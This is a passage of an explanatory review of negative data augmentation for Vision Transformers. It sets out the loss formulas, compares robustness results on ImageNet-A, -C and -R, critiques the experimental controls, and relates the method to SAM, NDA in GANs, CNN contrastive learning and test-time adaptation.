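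The L2 loss instead rewards a difference between the network's predictions for the original and the copy:

L_L2 = −‖p(original) − p(copy)‖₂

With the same three classes, if an intact dog and its copy both get probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss is 0. An even prediction for the copy lowers the loss to −0.79, and 98% confidence in "cat" lowers it to −1.37. The L2 loss is therefore lower for a confident mistake than for an uncertain answer, although a person would be unsure about an unrecognisable picture. Qin and colleagues measure the distance between probabilities because training became unstable when they maximised the distance between raw class scores. This is probably because raw scores can move apart without limit, while two sets of probabilities are never more than √2 apart.

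The contrastive loss compares the features that the network computes just before its last layer. Let sim(i, j) be the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, Pᵢ the other images in the batch with the same label as image i, and Qᵢ everything with which the program compares image i. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −(1/|Pᵢ|) Σ_{j in Pᵢ} ln [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σ_{k in Qᵢ} exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ]

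where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Reducing this loss makes image i more similar to others of its class and less similar to everything else in Qᵢ. In the ordinary version, Qᵢ contains the other 4,095 images in a pre-training batch. Negative augmentation adds all 4,096 altered copies, including the copy of image i itself.

### Gains of about a point

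The table gives top-1 accuracy for selected results, including some of the best and the clearest failure. RandAugment and AugMix are positive augmentations. RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes to each training image, and AugMix blends several altered versions of it. The researchers left out any changes that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. When they combined positive and negative augmentation, they made the negative copy from the positively augmented image.

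| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.5 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| with rotation, L2 | 73.2 | 3.8 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| with rotation, uniform | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| ViT-B/16, RandAugment | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| with rotation, uniform | 79.3 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 23.8 |
| with shuffling, L2 | 78.9 | 7.5 | 55.6 | 22.6 |
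| ViT-B/16, AugMix | 78.8 | 7.7 | 57.8 | 24.9 |
| with rotation, L2 | 79.0 | 8.3 | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| ViT-B/16, RandAugment, ImageNet-21k | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| with shuffling, L2 | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

For the plain ViT-B/16, rotation with the uniform loss added 1.6 points on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-R. RandAugment alone added 4.4 and 2.7, and AugMix 7.0 and 4.6. Negative augmentation still helped on top of either, so it isn't just a weaker substitute for them. (One printed difference is wrong. With RandAugment, rotation and the uniform loss, the paper gives the gain on ImageNet-C as 0.8, but the accuracies differ by 1.2.)

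Qin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, and accuracy did rise in 35 of the 36 comparisons on the three distribution-shift sets. They tested each of the three alterations with both the uniform and L2 losses, on top of both RandAugment and AugMix. The exception was shuffling with the L2 loss and RandAugment, which lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 23.0% to 22.6%.

These 36 comparisons are weaker evidence than 36 independent ones would be, because they share two baseline networks, each apparently trained once. If a baseline turned out slightly worse than usual, every gain measured against it would be too large. The researchers repeated training only in the ImageNet-21k setting, with four runs. The gains there were between 0.8 and 1.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 or less, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In the other settings, a gain of 0.2 or 0.4 could easily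 be noise.

Qin and colleagues also report that the benefit grows with the severity of the corruption. With RandAugment, rotation and the L2 loss, the gains at ImageNet-C's five severity levels were 0.7, 1.1, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But the baseline makes more than twice as many errors at the highest level as at the lowest, so there is more to correct. Negative augmentation removed 2.4% to 3.8% of the errors at each level, and the share at level 5 (2.7%) was almost as low as at level 1.

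The largest gain came on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes. A ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 improved from 91.8% to 92.6% accuracy on clean images and from 74.6% to 77.0% on corrupted ones. This run used shuffling and the uniform loss only during fine-tuning.

On ImageNet, the best stage for negative augmentation varied. With RandAugment, shuffling and the uniform loss, using the negative copies only in fine-tuning barely helped. Using them only in pre-training raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 56.2%, the same as using them in both stages. This is unsurprising, since pre-training goes through the dataset 300 times and fine-tuning only about eight. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, however, using shuffled copies with the L2 loss only in fine-tuning gave 67.9% on ImageNet-C, almost the full gain. ImageNet-R accuracy was clearly highest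 when both stages used them.

The size of the pieces seemed to matter little. Pieces between 16 and 96 pixels wide gave accuracies within half a point of one another on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. But many of the gains are no larger than half a point, so this test could easily miss a difference that matters.

### Could any good regulariser do the same?

Negative augmentation doubles the number of images the network processes at each step, which might help by itself. To test this, Qin and colleagues trained the plain ViT-B/16 with batches of 8,192 images. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0% on ImageNet and from 20.3% to 19.3% on ImageNet-R, so they concluded that the negative copies caused the improvement.

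In this control, the researchers kept the number of passes through the dataset at 300, so doubling the batch size halved the number of weight updates, from about 94,000 to 47,000. The network trained with negative copies had the full 94,000, so the control's lower accuracy may simply be due to having fewer updates. A fairer control would keep the number of updates the same and give the network a second, positively augmented copy of each image.

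The contrastive results include a better comparison, because Qin and colleagues also trained networks with the contrastive loss but without altered copies.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| Contrastive, no copies | 78.7 | 8.1 | 53.5 | 22.8 |
| Contrastive, rotated copies | 78.9 | 8.6 | 54.1 | 23.6 |
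| RandAugment, contrastive, no copies | 79.7 | 8.9 | 57.6 | 24.7 |
| RandAugment, contrastive, shuffled copies | 79.7 | 8.9 | 57.8 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet-21k, RandAugment, contrastive, no copies | 84.1 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, RandAugment, contrastive, shuffled copies | 84.3 | 30.8 | 68.1 | 38.6 |

Even without altered copies, the contrastive loss gives higher accuracy than rotated copies with the uniform loss on all four test sets. The contrastive loss and rotated copies add 3.3 points to the plain network's accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the copies account for only 0.6 of them. With RandAugment, shuffled copies add 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the other test sets. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, they raise accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.1 points and lower it on ImageNet-R by 0.6. Qin and colleagues recommend the contrastive loss to practitioners. It gives the highest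 accuracy in most settings, but mainly for reasons unrelated to shuffled or rotated patches.

Even a change to the optimiser can do much more for a plain ViT. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well after a small change:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

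At each step, SAM estimates which small change ε to the weights w would increase the loss most. It then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. With SAM, a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet improved from 74.6% to 79.9% on ImageNet, from 46.6% to 56.5% on ImageNet-C and from 20.1% to 26.4% on ImageNet-R.

The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used smaller images and started from a less accurate baseline. But SAM does nothing specifically to discourage reliance on patch features, and its gains were several times larger. A plain ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet evidently benefits a lot from regularisation in general, so an improvement of one or two points in that setting is weak evidence that the features that survive shuffling were the problem.

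The ImageNet-21k runs with the L2 loss are harder to explain this way. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, while accuracy on all three distribution-shift sets rose by 0.8 or more. SAM also raised ordinary accuracy substantially, so the shuffled copies may have had a more specific effect here.

Tests on cue-conflict images also suggest that negative augmentation somewhat changes which features the networks use. In Qin's experiments, rotation with the uniform loss lowered the plain ViT-B/16's texture share from 71.7% to 66.5%. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, shuffling with the L2 loss lowered it from 57.5% to 54.7%. These reductions are small, and both networks still chose the texture more often than the shape. A reduction is expected, since shuffling favours texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that a vision-language model chose the shape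 in only 8.4% of cue-conflict images that had been cut into 28 by 28 patches and shuffled.

### The same idea in convolutional networks

Qin and colleagues took the idea of negative augmentation from *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021), which applied it mainly to image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Sinha and colleagues gave the discriminator jigsaw images, made by shuffling the parts of real photographs, as extra fakes. Before this, their discriminator could hardly distinguish a real image from its jigsaw version.

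The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones statistically and is lower when they are more alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using jigsaw images as fakes reduced the FID from 18.64 to 12.61. Adding them to the real images instead raised it to 98.09. Gaussian noise used as the negative example gave 18.72, no better than the baseline. They argue that a useful negative example has realistic local detail but the wrong overall structure.

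Qin's study lacks a control like the noise experiment. If training with the uniform loss on noise images improved a ViT as much as training on shuffled photographs does, the benefit would have little to do with the features that survive shuffling.

Sinha and colleagues also used jigsaw negatives to train image classifiers, but only in the first stage, when the network learns features from unlabelled images. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on each of three datasets, such as from 69.41% to 69.95% on ImageNet-100. They didn't test these classifiers under distribution shift.

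Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) ran such tests with CNNs in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*. They made each negative by cutting square patches, 16 to 72 pixels wide, from random places in a photograph and tiling them into a new image. The CNN learned to give two ordinary views of a photograph similar features and the tiled version different ones. A constant α set the strength of the penalty on the tiled version. The researchers then used labels to train a linear classifier on the features. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on ImageNet-100 and the matching classes of the other datasets.

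| Tiled negatives | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-C | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 43.1 | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| α = 2 | 79.4 | 45.1 | 31.8 | 34.8 |
| α = 3 | 75.6 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The stronger penalty raised accuracy by 5.8 points on sketches and 4.0 on ImageNet-R. (The paper's text gives 5.97 for ImageNet-R, which doesn't match its table.) On the full ImageNet, a single run with α = 2 gained only about a point on each of these two sets and barely changed the corruption error. So the remedy isn't specific to ViTs, and on the full dataset it helped a CNN about as modestly as it helped in most of Qin's experiments. The results can't be compared directly, because neither study trained a CNN on labelled images with Qin's losses.

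The stronger penalty also lowered the CNN's ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points. One reason is that dog breeds often have similar shapes and differ in their coats. With α = 3, the network still recognised 97.7% of dogs as some kind of dog, almost the same as before, but its accuracy at naming the breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. Ge and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture is the right cue for every task.

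*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) tries to preserve both cues. It trains on cue-conflict images and divides the label between the two classes:

ỹ = γ y_shape + (1 − γ) y_texture

With γ = 0.8, an image of a cat with an elephant's skin gets a label of 80% cat and 20% elephant. The uniform loss does not reward recognising the texture in an altered copy.

### Near-chance accuracy on altered images

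After training with any of the three losses, Qin's ViTs scored close to random guessing on the altered images, which ordinary ViTs classify far better than chance. Their accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary photographs and mostly rose under distribution shift. A ViT therefore doesn't need to tolerate shuffling to be robust to corruptions and renditions. Training can also increase this tolerance, as Patch Mixing does in ConvNeXt.

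It is less clear whether the networks stopped using the surviving features on intact images. A network could reduce the loss by learning to detect altered images and suppress its usual answer for them, while still using the same local features on intact ones.

The sizes of the changes suggest that something like this happened, at least partly. Accuracy on altered images fell almost to zero, but the texture share fell by about five points at most, and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by about one point. If the networks had abandoned the surviving features, and those features had been a main cause of their fragility, we would expect larger gains. Mao's discrete tokens, which make local detail harder to use in every image, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than ten points.

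Detecting the alteration may still teach a ViT something useful. When the shuffle lines up with the patch grid, no token contains a seam, so the network has to detect that neighbouring patches don't fit together. That requires learning something about how the parts of a picture are normally arranged.

Ge and colleagues considered the same shortcut for their CNNs. Their tiled images contain straight artificial lines, which a single convolutional layer could detect. They varied the patch size to make this harder, and also compared photographs with synthetic textures that had no such lines. Although training never penalised similarity to these textures, the average similarity between a photograph's features and those of its texture version fell from 0.41 to 0.35 with α = 2 and to 0.19 with α = 3, so the CNNs must have learned more than how to detect lines. A similar test on Qin's ViTs would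 show whether their features changed in the same way.

Qin and colleagues also present the near-chance accuracy as a sign that the ViTs now behave more like people. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network is unsure or confidently wrong, and the L2 loss favours confident mistakes.

They also didn't run PatchDrop on the retrained networks, so their study doesn't show whether a ViT that loses its tolerance of shuffling also loses its tolerance of missing patches. The stylised DeiT models showed that the two tolerances needn't go together, but infill is a particular concern because it trains the network to be unsure, or to change its answer, when something covers the centre of the picture, as real occluders often do. A network trained with infilled copies might therefore become slightly better at recognising cartoons but worse at recognising half-hidden cars.

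### Later uses of shuffled copies

No other group appears to have repeated Qin's ViT experiments, but researchers have used the comparison between an image and its shuffled copy for other purposes. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) applies it to networks that continue to learn from unlabelled test images. Such a network treats its own predictions as labels, so it needs to know which ones to trust. Earlier methods trusted confident predictions. The paper adds a second measure, the fall in the probability of the predicted class ŷ when a transformation such as patch shuffling destroys the object:

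PLPD = p(ŷ | original) − p(ŷ | altered copy)

If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the difference is 0.6, and the prediction probably depended on the bird's shape. If it falls only to 0.85, the prediction may have depended on the water. The method learns only from images with a confident prediction and a large difference. On a dataset in which the background is often misleading, the earlier methods did worse than no adaptation on the hardest group of images, while the new one did better.

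This method shares the assumption in Qin's work that a prediction is suspect if it stays the same after the image's patches are shuffled. But it uses that assumption to select images rather than to train the network to fail on shuffled ones.

*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* takes the opposite approach, training the network to be less sensitive to damaged patches. It reports that covering 10% of the patches with random noise can severely reduce a ViT's accuracy. This aim is compatible with that of negative augmentation, because an image with a tenth of its patches missing usually still shows its object.

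In some tasks, a fully shuffled image keeps its correct label. *Patch and Shuffle* (2025) classifies the surface texture of cement-based materials in automated construction. It shuffles pieces of the training images without changing their labels and attributes part of the resulting gain in accuracy to more varied training data. Shuffling works as a positive augmentation here because the label is the texture.
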